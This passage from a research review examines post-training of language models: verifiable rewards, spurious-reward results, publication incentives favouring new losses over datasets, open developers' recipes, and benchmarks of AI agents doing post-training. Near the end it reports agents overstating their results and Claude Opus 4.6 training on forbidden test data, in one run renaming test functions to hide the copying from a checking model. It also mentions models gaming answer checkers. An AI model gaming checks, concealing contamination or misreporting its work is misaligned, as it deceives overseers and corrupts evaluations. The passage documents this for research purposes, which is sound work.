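Data work for RLVR involves supplying problems with answers that a program can check, and writing that program. Nobody has to write example answers or label preferences. A model that uses tools also needs an environment to act in, such as a code repository with tests it can run.

The problems must suit the model that trains on them. If the model answers each problem eight times, a problem it solves half the time yields both right and wrong answers in 99% of groups, compared with only 8% for a problem it solves 1% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) therefore argues against giving every problem the same number of answers, since hard problems may need more than eight and easy ones fewer. He et al. estimate that filtering out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong would remove about half of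 the examples for R1-Distill-1.5B. A problem set can also become too easy as the model improves.

Khatri and colleagues tested two filters for difficulty. One dropped unanimous groups from each batch, and the other permanently removed any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Both raised the ceiling in the first round. In the second round, undoing either choice had little effect on the ceiling, just as with the loss. Filtering a fixed set of problems, at least, was no more powerful than changing the loss. The study did not compare different sources of maths problems, so it can't show how much it would help to use better ones.

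Liu and colleagues removed many problems whose answer was just "true" or "false", because a model can get those right with faulty reasoning, and the reward then reinforces that reasoning.

Checkers have similar weaknesses. JustRL tested two changes meant to improve its training recipe. With a penalty for very long answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. With both the penalty and a checker that rejected fewer correct answers, it levelled off at 45%. The paper suggests that the original checker, which requires an exact format, may have pushed the model to be more precise. It did not test the new checker without the length penalty, so the checker's separate effect is unknown.

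A model can also learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, because they earn reward. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that whether this happens depends partly on the model. A weak model may never write an answer that the checker wrongly accepts. Llama 3.1 8B resisted this behavior even after researchers had primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

### When random rewards work

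The starting model can make even a useless training signal look good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several kinds of reward. The gains on MATH-500 were:

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

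Random rewards gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. They often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

This is surprising because random rewards should raise and lower the probability of any answer, right or wrong, equally often, so the changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clip. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the clip takes effect. A word at 90% never reaches the limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

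Others blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers.

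Contamination may not fully explain why random rewards improve performance. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a model of how they can help without it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took OLMo 2 at different points in its development and trained it on artificial maths problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, while some runs on much later versions reached high accuracy with random ones. This suggests that the gains depend heavily on what the model learned before post-training.

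Part of the gain could also come from how the starting model was tested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among the papers with discrepancies. A starting score that is too low, perhaps because the model used the wrong format, makes any training look better.

A 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math may therefore have little to do with the new loss function or problem set being tested. Training with random rewards as a control, and on more than one model family, would reveal many such cases. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points.

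### A new approach or a new term?

RLVR is the main counterexample to the view that algorithms matter little. Switching from training on fixed pairs of answers to training on new answers that a program checks was an algorithmic change, and it had large effects. Plain GRPO raised R1-Distill-1.5B's score by 17 points across nine tests. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests, Open Reasoner Zero's reinforcement learning raised the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500, compared with 77.1% for Qwen's own post-trained version.

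RLVR differs from most new losses because it changed which answers the model learns from and how those answers are judged, while a loss like Dr. GRPO changes only how much each problem counts. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO did about as well as GRPO on maths once it also trained on fresh, checked answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the cycle of writing and checking answers, which works with more than one loss. Researchers still had to develop that cycle, and they would have missed it if they had worked only on datasets of fixed pairs.

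The new approach also depended on data. It needed many problems with checkable answers and a pretrained model that could already solve some of them. If either were missing, every group of sampled answers would have identical scores or none, and no version of GRPO could learn from it.

Reinforcement learning also produced data for other methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that others had made by running SFT on the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B with long written-out solutions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.3% on AIME 2025 before SFT, and the SFT models s1.1, OpenThinker and OpenThinker2 scored 21.0%, 26.0% and 41.0%. Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 15.7%. OpenThinker2 did worse than OpenThinker on MATH-500, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as a sign that its data had been fitted too closely to certain tests. The range among the three SFT models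 seems to be strong evidence for data work, but the solutions for s1.1 and OpenThinker came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to write them through reinforcement learning.

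## Why might a new loss be easier to publish than a better dataset?

Fair comparisons find only small differences between tuned pairwise losses, yet researchers kept publishing new ones and testing them on old datasets. One explanation is that a new loss is easier to publish than a better dataset. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing how often conferences accept the two kinds of paper when their quality is similar. The existing evidence is about possible reasons a loss would be easier to publish, and it is much stronger for some reasons than for others.

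### Prestige

Sociologists and engineers have long complained that data work earns little credit. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people building AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The title quotes one of them. Interviewees described work on models as the way to gain prestige and move up. Papers on models brought citations, which helped people compete for jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were slow to make, and employers found them hard to track or reward.

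In the same interviews, 92% of people reported at least one "data cascade", a chain of events in which a data problem causes harm later, and 45.3% reported two or more. For example, models trained to detect eye disease on clean images failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them. These percentages measure how often bad data caused trouble, but Sambasivan and colleagues don't report how many interviewees thought that model work brought more prestige. They attribute one type of cascade, which 32.1% had experienced, to "conflicting reward systems", but this refers to people such as nurses and farmers who had to collect data on top of their normal work, often without adequate pay.

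The people interviewed were also very different from post-training researchers. They all worked on applications where mistakes could hurt people, such as cancer diagnosis or credit. Only five worked mainly on language, and only nine worked in universities. The interviews took place in mid-2020, before preference datasets were common. Sambasivan and colleagues believe the same problems exist throughout AI, but their interviews can't show how strong those problems are among people who train chatbots.

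However, a good preference dataset can make its creators well known, since every paper that trains on a dataset such as UltraFeedback has to name it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has had a separate track for datasets since 2021. NeurIPS (2025) describes the track as continuously growing and lists best-paper awards for each year from 2021 to 2024. A separate track can suggest lower status, though, and Sambasivan and colleagues complain that datasets end up outside the mainstream of conferences.

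### What conferences ask reviewers to value

The written rules of the main conferences don't require a new algorithm. ICML asks its 2026 reviewers whether a paper introduces "new tasks, methods, theory, data, or perspectives", and tells them that new insights into existing methods are equally valuable. NeurIPS gives reviewers in its main track almost the same advice, but its examples of originality include tasks, metrics and methods and leave out data, which it mentions under significance. ICLR tells reviewers that a paper must contribute new knowledge but doesn't need to beat the best existing results.

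ICLR's guide also contains two sample reviews, both of papers that propose a reinforcement learning algorithm. A new reviewer can learn from them how to judge an algorithm, but gets no example of how to judge a dataset. The sample that recommends rejection would be a good model for reviews of new losses. Its writer complains that most of the results aren't statistically significant, and suspects that the older algorithm did badly only because nobody had tuned it for the task.

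The mistakes that conference organisers warn reviewers against are a better guide to how reviewers behave than instructions, which show what organisers want. ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, and its reviewer guide cites a reviewer who dismissed a paper because it mostly described a corpus and how it was collected. The guide also tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method is simple or its results are negative. Reviewers who did so would penalise a paper that improves a dataset by deleting bad examples, or one that finds no benefit from a new loss. The guide cites only one dismissed corpus paper, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

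The same guide warns that more novel papers tend to be harder to publish, because reviewers can be too conservative. If so, a variant of DPO may be easier to publish, because it is new enough to have its own name but reviewers still know which baselines and benchmarks to expect.

*Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) notes that nearly every call for papers asks for "novel" work without defining the term, and suggests that people mostly take it to mean a new algorithm or model. This was one researcher's impression, not based on a count.

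In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied how authors present their work in 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. The papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and annotators coded the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each (*Automating Ambiguity*, 2022). Agreement between annotators was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They found 59 values. Authors most often justified their papers by performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty.

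A paper on a new loss can easily appeal to most of these values by building on DPO, changing the formula and reporting a higher score. But a dataset that raises scores can appeal to them too, and novelty in this list doesn't have to mean a new algorithm. The study also covers only the text of successful papers, so it can't show what reviewers reward. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended the approach to other parts of computer science. Its shorter list of ten values again includes performance and novelty, but also openness and simplicity.

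*Are We Truly Innovating?* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 peer reviews and describes judgements of originality as opaque, inconsistent and often based on an incomplete comparison with earlier work. Such reviewing could help new losses, since a reviewer who doesn't know the DPO variants may not notice that a formula is a known one with a different curve. It could equally help a dataset that mostly repackages older ones.

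Researchers could test directly whether new losses are easier to publish by sorting ICLR's post-training submissions into papers on losses and papers on data, then comparing the acceptance rates. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. ICML and NeurIPS publish reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so their records would give a less reliable answer.

### Extra conditions for dataset papers

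At NeurIPS, a paper whose main contribution is a new dataset belongs in the separate track, which the conference renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" in 2026. A dataset there has to meet conditions that a formula does not:

- The authors must describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format, and document its known biases, sensitive content and intended uses.
- They must submit the final version of the data with the paper, and reviewers must be able to get it without asking the authors personally.
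- They must make the data public before the proceedings appear.

NeurIPS rejected submissions without review if they clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. Incomplete documentation is a smaller problem. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), say in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that it will be flagged during review. They offer authors an online editor and a program that checks the file.

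The track also restricts what a dataset paper can be about. Reviewers are told that "datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own", so authors must explain what claims about AI systems their data can support. NeurIPS (2026) accepts training datasets if authors show that training on them improves results, for example in task performance or alignment. A dataset with only the "potential" to improve results is out of scope.

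These conditions take time to meet, but there are good reasons for most of them. A reader can check a short formula by looking at it, whereas UltraFeedback's faulty scores went unnoticed until people sorted the examples and read them. It also seems fair to require evidence that a dataset improves results, since readers should expect the same of a new loss.

The rules differ most for theoretical papers, which give a new loss a route to publication that a training dataset lacks. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theoretical paper in the main track for having no experiments, so a new loss with an interesting proof can qualify without anyone training a language model. IPO appeared at another conference, AISTATS, with only toy experiments.

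The finding that a loss doesn't help is also hard to publish in the main track. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but requires them to be surprising and to change how researchers approach an important question. Another experiment in which tuned losses perform about equally would now surprise few people. The datasets track is more open to such work if the work's main subject is evaluation, since papers there can present negative results and don't need to beat a baseline (NeurIPS, 2026).

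### What $705 buys

Cost is the best-documented difference. Li puts the computing cost of the whole OXRL study, about 240 training runs, at roughly $705, or about $3 per run. The models generated the preference pairs, so this total includes no human labelling costs.

A team with $705 could not buy many human labels. HelpSteer, a small preference dataset by current standards, has 9,270 pairs in the version that Ivison and colleagues used, so the team could pay at most 7.6 cents per pair to label it. That would buy 14 seconds of work from a labeller at $20 an hour, hardly enough to read two answers, or 55 seconds at $5 an hour. Careful labelling takes longer, and quick labels brought little benefit in the Skywork experiments.

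The table compares several budgets. The labelling row is based on an assumed $20 an hour and five minutes per pair, and the computing rows use Li's rate of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Work | Basis | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Li's whole study | 235 GPU-hours | $705 |
| A test of 20 losses that could detect a 1-point gain | 3,060 runs like Li's | $9,000 |
| GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 | amount reported by Geng and colleagues | $10,000 |
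| Human labels for 9,270 pairs | 773 hours of labelling | $15,500 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight losses | 651 GPU-days | $47,000 |

The second row is calculated from the spread of 2.27 points among Li's DPO runs. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point at Li's strict threshold would require about 153 runs of each loss, instead of the study's five. A study of that size would still cost less than the labels, but 13 times as much as Li's. The careful comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues would cost about three times as much as the labels, at the assumed prices.

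Trying a new loss takes few resources, but testing it well takes a fair amount. If reviewers accept one run per method, researchers can publish without testing thoroughly and leave that work to others.

The high cost of human labels also can't explain a shortage of every kind of data paper. Argilla relabelled UltraFeedback by averaging ratings already in it, without collecting new judgements. GPT-4o's judgements for Tülu 3 cost less than 4 cents per pair, if the $10,000 covered all of the roughly 270,000 pairs. Researchers can also filter, mix or reweight existing datasets for about what it costs to test a loss.

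### A gain within days

A researcher with a new loss doesn't have to build the rest of the experiment. By mid-2024, according to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Hugging Face's popular training library TRL offered seven losses for its DPO trainer alone. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench had become the tests that academic papers were expected to use. With these tools and tests and a public recipe such as Zephyr's, a researcher could produce a result within a day.

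This setup makes comparisons easier because everything except the loss can stay the same. A new dataset usually changes the prompts, answers, labels and number of examples together, so researchers need further experiments to find out which of these mattered. They also have no simple score for the data itself. Sambasivan and colleagues found that practitioners judged data by the finished model's performance, which reveals problems late and gives little information about their source.

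But quick experiments also make it easy to find a gain that isn't there. Suppose a team invents ten losses that are all as good as DPO and trains one model with each. If the runs vary as much as Li's DPO runs did, the best of the ten will score about 3.5 points above DPO's true average by luck. At $3 per run, this costs $30. An honest team could still believe it had found an improvement, especially if it had forgotten the other nine results.

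A team that tries ten data filters and keeps the best one can benefit from the same luck. The danger is greater with losses only because each attempt takes so little preparation.

A real gain on a shared benchmark may not be worth much either. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found that the PPO models from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* scored well on AlpacaEval even after correction for length, but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". This judgement comes from using the models rather than from a controlled test, but it suggests that a method can score higher on the standard benchmark without producing an assistant that people would prefer to use.

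### Licences, secrecy and ageing data

Many preference datasets contain answers or labels from commercial models, and a company might sue people who use its models' output to train competing ones. In the 2024 roundup, Lambert mentions the threat of "substantial litigation" from OpenAI or another developer, but thinks open projects had become freer to use synthetic data. It is hard to tell how many datasets this threat prevented, but Zephyr's developers still published a recipe that relied on OpenAI's models.

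Secrecy is a clearer reason, because a company can describe a new loss in a paper and keep its training data private. It can't do this with a dataset paper at NeurIPS, where authors must release the data and may restrict access only for reasons such as medical privacy. NeurIPS explicitly forbids using restricted access to shield data behind a transfer agreement. Readers need the data to check the work, but the rule makes a company's best data unlikely to appear in the dataset track.

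A dataset may also go out of date as models improve. Guo and colleagues found that Llama learned more from new answers than from UltraFeedback's original ones. But the new answers came from the model being trained, so age was only one of the differences. Old datasets such as HH-RLHF are still in use.

A new loss may not stay in use longer than a dataset. R1 came out less than two years after DPO, and according to Timbers, nearly all the leading recipes then dropped DPO.

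### The case for working on losses

Some of these causes are also good reasons to study losses. A formula works on any preference pairs, in any language and with any model that can assign a probability to an answer. A team with private medical data can use a published loss without sharing the data. Preference pairs are harder to reuse because pairs that help one model can harm another. However, good tuning settings for a loss may not carry over to another model either.

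Other researchers can also check a new loss easily, because they can run many losses on the same model and data, as the controlled comparisons did. Having so many losses does less harm when a sceptic can retest 20 of them in a few days, provided the retests use enough runs and suitable settings.

Researchers can learn things from theory that would be expensive to discover by experiment. For example, the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO helps explain how a model can improve from answers worse than its own. Work on the loss can therefore lead to better choices of data.

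Low costs matter most to students and small groups. Someone who can't hire labellers or train a large model can still come up with a new loss and test it for a few dollars. In the roundup, Lambert writes that a new field naturally grows broader while newcomers make their first contributions. Producing many small variants may therefore be part of how people learn to do research in a field. Lambert nonetheless expected the best academics and open-source developers to stand out through their work on datasets, and wanted the field to study fewer algorithms in more depth.

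The boldest defence of research on new losses is that one success can save as much computing as many failures use. With Ivison and colleagues' model, a DPO run took nine hours, about 63 fewer than PPO. Suppose that researchers test 100 losses, all of them useless, with 20 nine-hour runs for each. This wastes 18,000 hours on the same hardware. Using DPO instead of PPO for about 290 runs would save that much.

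The calculation leaves out PPO's slightly better scores and the researchers' time, which probably costs more than the computing. It also leaves out DPO's greatest benefit, which was to make preference training possible for many groups that realistically would have done none.

However, DPO's success is poor evidence of what another variant of DPO is likely to achieve. DPO succeeded because it removed whole parts of the RLHF pipeline, just as GRPO later removed PPO's value model. A loss that only changes the shape of the loss curve needs the same data and nearly the same compute, so it is useful only if it produces better results, which fair comparisons have seldom found. Rare successes like DPO are a good reason to look for algorithms that change what training needs, but a much weaker reason to publish another loss that doesn't.

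### Would the reason survive without publication?

One way to separate sound reasons from distorted incentives is to imagine a researcher who wants a better model and gets no credit for papers. This researcher would still try ideas that need few resources before those that need many, and would value a formula that works on many datasets. Theory and standard tests for quick comparison would also remain useful.

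A researcher who cared only about improving the model would have no use for a lucky run whose gain disappears on retesting, a new name for a method, or a comparison with a badly tuned version of DPO. They would value deleting mislabelled pairs as much as a proof if both helped equally. When reviewers accept single runs and weak baselines, or look down on simple fixes to data, they reward work that this researcher would skip.

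Cost is the hardest cause to classify. It is sensible for a student with $700 to test a loss instead of hiring labellers. But if hundreds of people do the same, the field gets many small experiments on the same few datasets. Two hundred such budgets come to $140,000, enough to label a new dataset of about 84,000 pairs at the rates assumed above. No single student can buy that dataset, and helping to create it may do less for a career than being first author of a paper on a new loss.

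## How do the developers of models divide their effort?

Developers who train a model for release have little use for a new loss that doesn't improve the model. Their choices are therefore a useful check on the research literature, although some developers publish nearly everything they do and others very little.

### Old losses and new data

The best-documented open models still use DPO or something close to it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used DPO for Tülu 3 in November 2024 and for Olmo 3 a year later. SmolLM3, which Hugging Face released in July 2025, used Anchored Preference Optimization, a 2024 variant of DPO, and Lambert lists it as a DPO model. For Nemotron 3, in December 2025, Nvidia combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization, a 2024 method that evaluates each answer separately, as KTO does. By then researchers had published dozens of alternatives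 to DPO, but these teams had adopted very few.

The fullest account of such a recipe is *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025). For the 7-billion-parameter version of their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, they collected about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They name DPO in a single sentence and leave its settings to an appendix. Most of their discussion of preference training covers the prompts, the models that wrote the answers, and the filters.

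To choose the SFT data, the team trained a separate model for each candidate source, adding at most 100,000 examples from that source to a base mixture. Examples with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such instructions, from 35.7% to 70.4%, but lowered a coding score from 35.4% to 25.0%. Almost every source helped on at least one test, so they had to decide how much of each to include.

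Algorithms got more attention in the reinforcement learning stage. Ettinger and colleagues give the loss in full and list seven changes to GRPO, most of them based on DAPO, Dr. GRPO and other published work. So they used published variants of GRPO much more than published variants of DPO.

A lot of the developers' work went into speeding up training, which had little to do with either the loss or the data. In a typical reinforcement learning run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, but the training itself took only 125. The rest was spent waiting for the model to finish writing answers, which could be up to 32,000 tokens long. The developers rewrote the software so that processors no longer sat idle, which raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. A run that had taken about 15 days now took six, with similar results.

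### How the pairs for Olmo 3 changed

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the team began with a method like UltraFeedback's. They used newer models to write the answers and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives the average score on nine tests after DPO on each set of pairs.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Older pairs, made for OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
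| Newer writers and newer judge | 55.4 |
| Also some weak writers for every prompt | 56.3 |
| Also the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Using better writers and a better judge did not improve the results. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new answers were all so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. When they made the rejected answers worse, the average score rose by 2 points.

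Combining the two kinds of pairs added another 2.8 points to the result from delta learning alone. About 70% of that gain came from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. The pairs clearly mattered, since the first attempt at new data and the final mixture scored 5 points apart. But we can't tell from the table how much another loss would have changed the average.

The results for the reasoning model are better evidence that the type of loss can matter. SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered the model's average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2 on those tests. When the team paired the same answers with worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and used DPO, the average rose to 72.9. The 8.4-point difference between the two methods comes from the rejected answers and from a loss that makes use of them.

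### What delta learning needed outside the paper

Delta learning started as an academic finding that a model can learn from pairs of weak answers if one is better than the other. In the slides for *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe using it to build Olmo 3, where they ran into some problems that would never have shown up in the original experiments.

Development models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Answers written by other companies' models sometimes mention those models by name, and a student model trained on the answers can learn to do the same. The final recipe filters out chosen answers that name these models but not rejected ones, on the theory that a bad rejected answer may still provide a useful contrast.

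Length caused more trouble because the larger Qwen model tends to write more, so DPO trained the student to be long-winded as well as accurate. In a fifth of the delta learning pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Geng and Lambert also recall models that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which they traced to this bias toward length.

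The team responded by keeping only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on maths tests, but people who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise model. That model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that a model limited to 8,000 tokens per answer learns more if it wastes fewer of them.

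Finding the right mixture of prompts was largely trial and error. Adding more coding prompts, for example, made the model worse at coding. The team chose nine mixtures by intuition and compared them with a nearly random sample, and one of the nine performed best. The right number of pairs depended on the test. AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME maths competition were still rising.

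Geng and Lambert compare two SFT models, A and B. Model B was better after SFT, but model A was much better after both were trained with DPO. A team that chose its SFT data by comparing the models before DPO would have discarded the data that led to the better final model. Experiments that compare losses or preference datasets on one fixed SFT model could go wrong in the same way, because a different starting model might change which loss or dataset performs best.

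Some side effects became known only after the release. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026) measured how often models sycophantically agree with users. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

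DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, including unwanted habits. This risk is greater if the same two models write every pair, because the student can learn to imitate the larger model's style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) therefore tries using several models to write the chosen answers and several to write the rejected ones, which makes it harder for the student to learn the preference from superficial features alone.

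### How far Lambert's judgement reaches

In a lecture on DPO, just after listing its variants, Lambert said that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. His view carries some weight because he helped build Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. But all three used DPO and learned from answers that stronger models had written, so his experience may not apply to developers who work differently. He also has an obvious interest in this recipe because he helped create it.

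The judgement also doesn't cover every algorithm. In the same lecture, Lambert says that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and he thinks most laboratories have enough engineers to get better results with other methods. He suspects that DPO helps Olmo because SFT on the output of many different teachers leaves minor flaws in the model, which preference training then corrects. If he is right, DPO would do less for a developer with cleaner data.

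Some choices depend on neither loss functions nor data. In the conversation with Timbers on Interconnects, Lambert says that Ai2 added reasoning to its existing three-stage recipe instead of recreating DeepSeek-R1's. Adding to the existing recipe was easier but would probably limit the model's eventual performance more. He says the recipe is simple largely because Ai2 is small, and a complicated recipe needs many people working in parallel.

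Timbers suspects that fashion also influences developers' choices. Most developers had dropped the traditional RLHF stage, but Nvidia kept one for Nemotron 3 Super and, by Timbers's account, made large gains with it. Two other developers published schedules for how random a model's answers should be during training. One schedule lowered the randomness over time and the other raised it, and each developer reported that its own approach was the right one. A method's popularity among developers is therefore only moderate evidence that it works better.

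### Specialists merged into one model

In 2026 several leading developers did adopt a new algorithm. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, call it multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The new recipe works as follows:

1. The developer trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as maths, coding or web search, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
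2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains.
3. For each answer, the program picks the specialist in that domain and computes how likely the specialist would have been to write each token.
4. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student and the specialist, measured on the student's own answers:

average of log(p_student(token)/p_specialist(token))

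If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the specialist gives it 5%, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the specialist gives it 80%, the logarithm is −0.47, and training makes the token more likely. This loss gives the student feedback on every token, whereas RLVR usually provides one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. Because the student generates the answers, training corrects the student's own mistakes.

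Lambert and Timbers trace the recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, which had about six specialists in January 2026. DeepSeek V4 in April and Nemotron 3 Ultra in June each used more than ten. The recipe spread partly because reinforcement learning on maths, coding and tool use in a single run eventually makes the model better at one and worse at another. It also lets separate teams each work on their own specialist. And it is easy to add. Timbers says a developer who already has a reinforcement learning system needs to change only a few parts of it.

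None of this shows how much of the improvement comes from the new loss. DeepSeek V3.2 had already combined six specialists in December 2025, using SFT on their answers and then GRPO. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 merged three specialists through SFT in June 2026, and the published recipe for Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention the new method. Timbers does not know how much better on-policy distillation is than SFT on the specialists' answers. A fair test would merge the same specialists both ways. Lambert would like Nvidia to release its specialists so that outsiders could study such questions.

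The method also depends on data. Nvidia found that it could not merge specialists well if their training had differed too much from the student's. It suspects that the specialists and the student had learned to reason differently from different SFT data, which made the specialists unreliable at scoring the student's answers. Making good specialists is also a large job. Lambert describes Nvidia's account of Nemotron 3 Ultra as mostly a list of ways to make them, with about 15 pages on the different domains.

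### What the largest laboratories reveal

The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the training data includes public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. That description doesn't show how OpenAI divides its effort between data and algorithms. Lambert used to ask laboratories how they divide their computing power, and found this one of the hardest things to get them to share, because it reveals where they expect progress.

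Payments for human data and training environments can give outsiders only indirect evidence of how developers divide their effort. Data work often means paying many people outside the company, while the cost of testing a new loss is included in the overall computing bill. A laboratory could therefore spend far more on data than on algorithms even if it thought both equally important, or if the algorithm had produced most of the improvement.

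Budgets may also affect what gets published. Timbers thinks that buying data from vendors probably improves models, but that researchers learn less from it than from scientific work. Ai2 couldn't afford to buy much data, Timbers adds, so it had to rely on research. If other open laboratories and universities, which publish the most, can't afford much either, the literature will contain too little about purchased data, because the organisations that can afford it don't discuss it publicly.

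### What AI agents choose to work on

AI agents can now run post-training experiments themselves. They have no careers to advance, so one might hope their choices are free of the incentives that affect human researchers.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method that matched the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had never seen the paper about it. They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The agents also overstated their results in their reports.

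The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human method already known to work. Most human attempts at a new algorithm would probably fall well short of it too. A single method also can't show how agents would do on other problems. But if inventing a good algorithm is this difficult, an agent trying to improve a model quickly has reason to work on something else.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose any post-training method. Each agent got a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, but no training data or starter code.

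Every agent relied mainly on SFT. None tried PPO or KTO, and they tried DPO only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added GRPO after SFT in a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 3%, while agents from other companies used no reinforcement learning. The agents put most of their effort into the data, its format and the hyperparameters, sometimes going through as many as ten versions of a training script.

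In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to write Python functions, and it used the same loss function throughout. It first tried to train on 203,178 examples but ran out of time before the training finished. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model solved 28.7% of the test problems. After a final training run with two passes over 30,000 examples, the model solved 37.3%.

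These choices suited the task. The pretrained models often failed only because they gave their answers in the wrong format, which SFT can fix quickly. They scored 7.5% on average, and including a few worked examples in the prompt raised this to 18.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, far below the 51.1% scored by the developers' own post-trained versions. Ten hours is also short for reinforcement learning. The agents may also have picked SFT just because the internet is full of guides to it. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about what would work best with more time.

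Some of their data work was cheating. Rank and colleagues had forbidden training on test questions, but a model that checked the runs flagged 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs for contaminated data. In one of them, Claude had renamed functions from the test to make the copying harder to spot. Flagged runs received only the untrained model's score.

Later papers, such as *TrainExplorer* (2026), test newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on the same benchmark. Researchers have also built systems to help the agents. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), two that improved results focus on data. DataMaster searches for better ways to prepare it, and ANDES generates new examples in response to the model's weaknesses. A third, AutoTrainess, organises the whole process from planning to evaluation. Well-chosen data may help more on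 this benchmark than in a general assistant, because each model has to do well on only one test.

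## Has machine learning moved from models to data before?

Researchers had doubts about new losses before DPO appeared. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in image generation, image search and recommender systems retested published methods under fairer conditions, and much of the reported progress disappeared. From 2021, others tried to draw attention to data, partly through contests that kept the training code the same and let entrants change only the examples.

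Because the retests compared algorithms on fixed data, they could show that new algorithms added little, but not that better data would have added more. For evidence on whether better data helps more, we have to look at the contests.

### Seven losses for generating images

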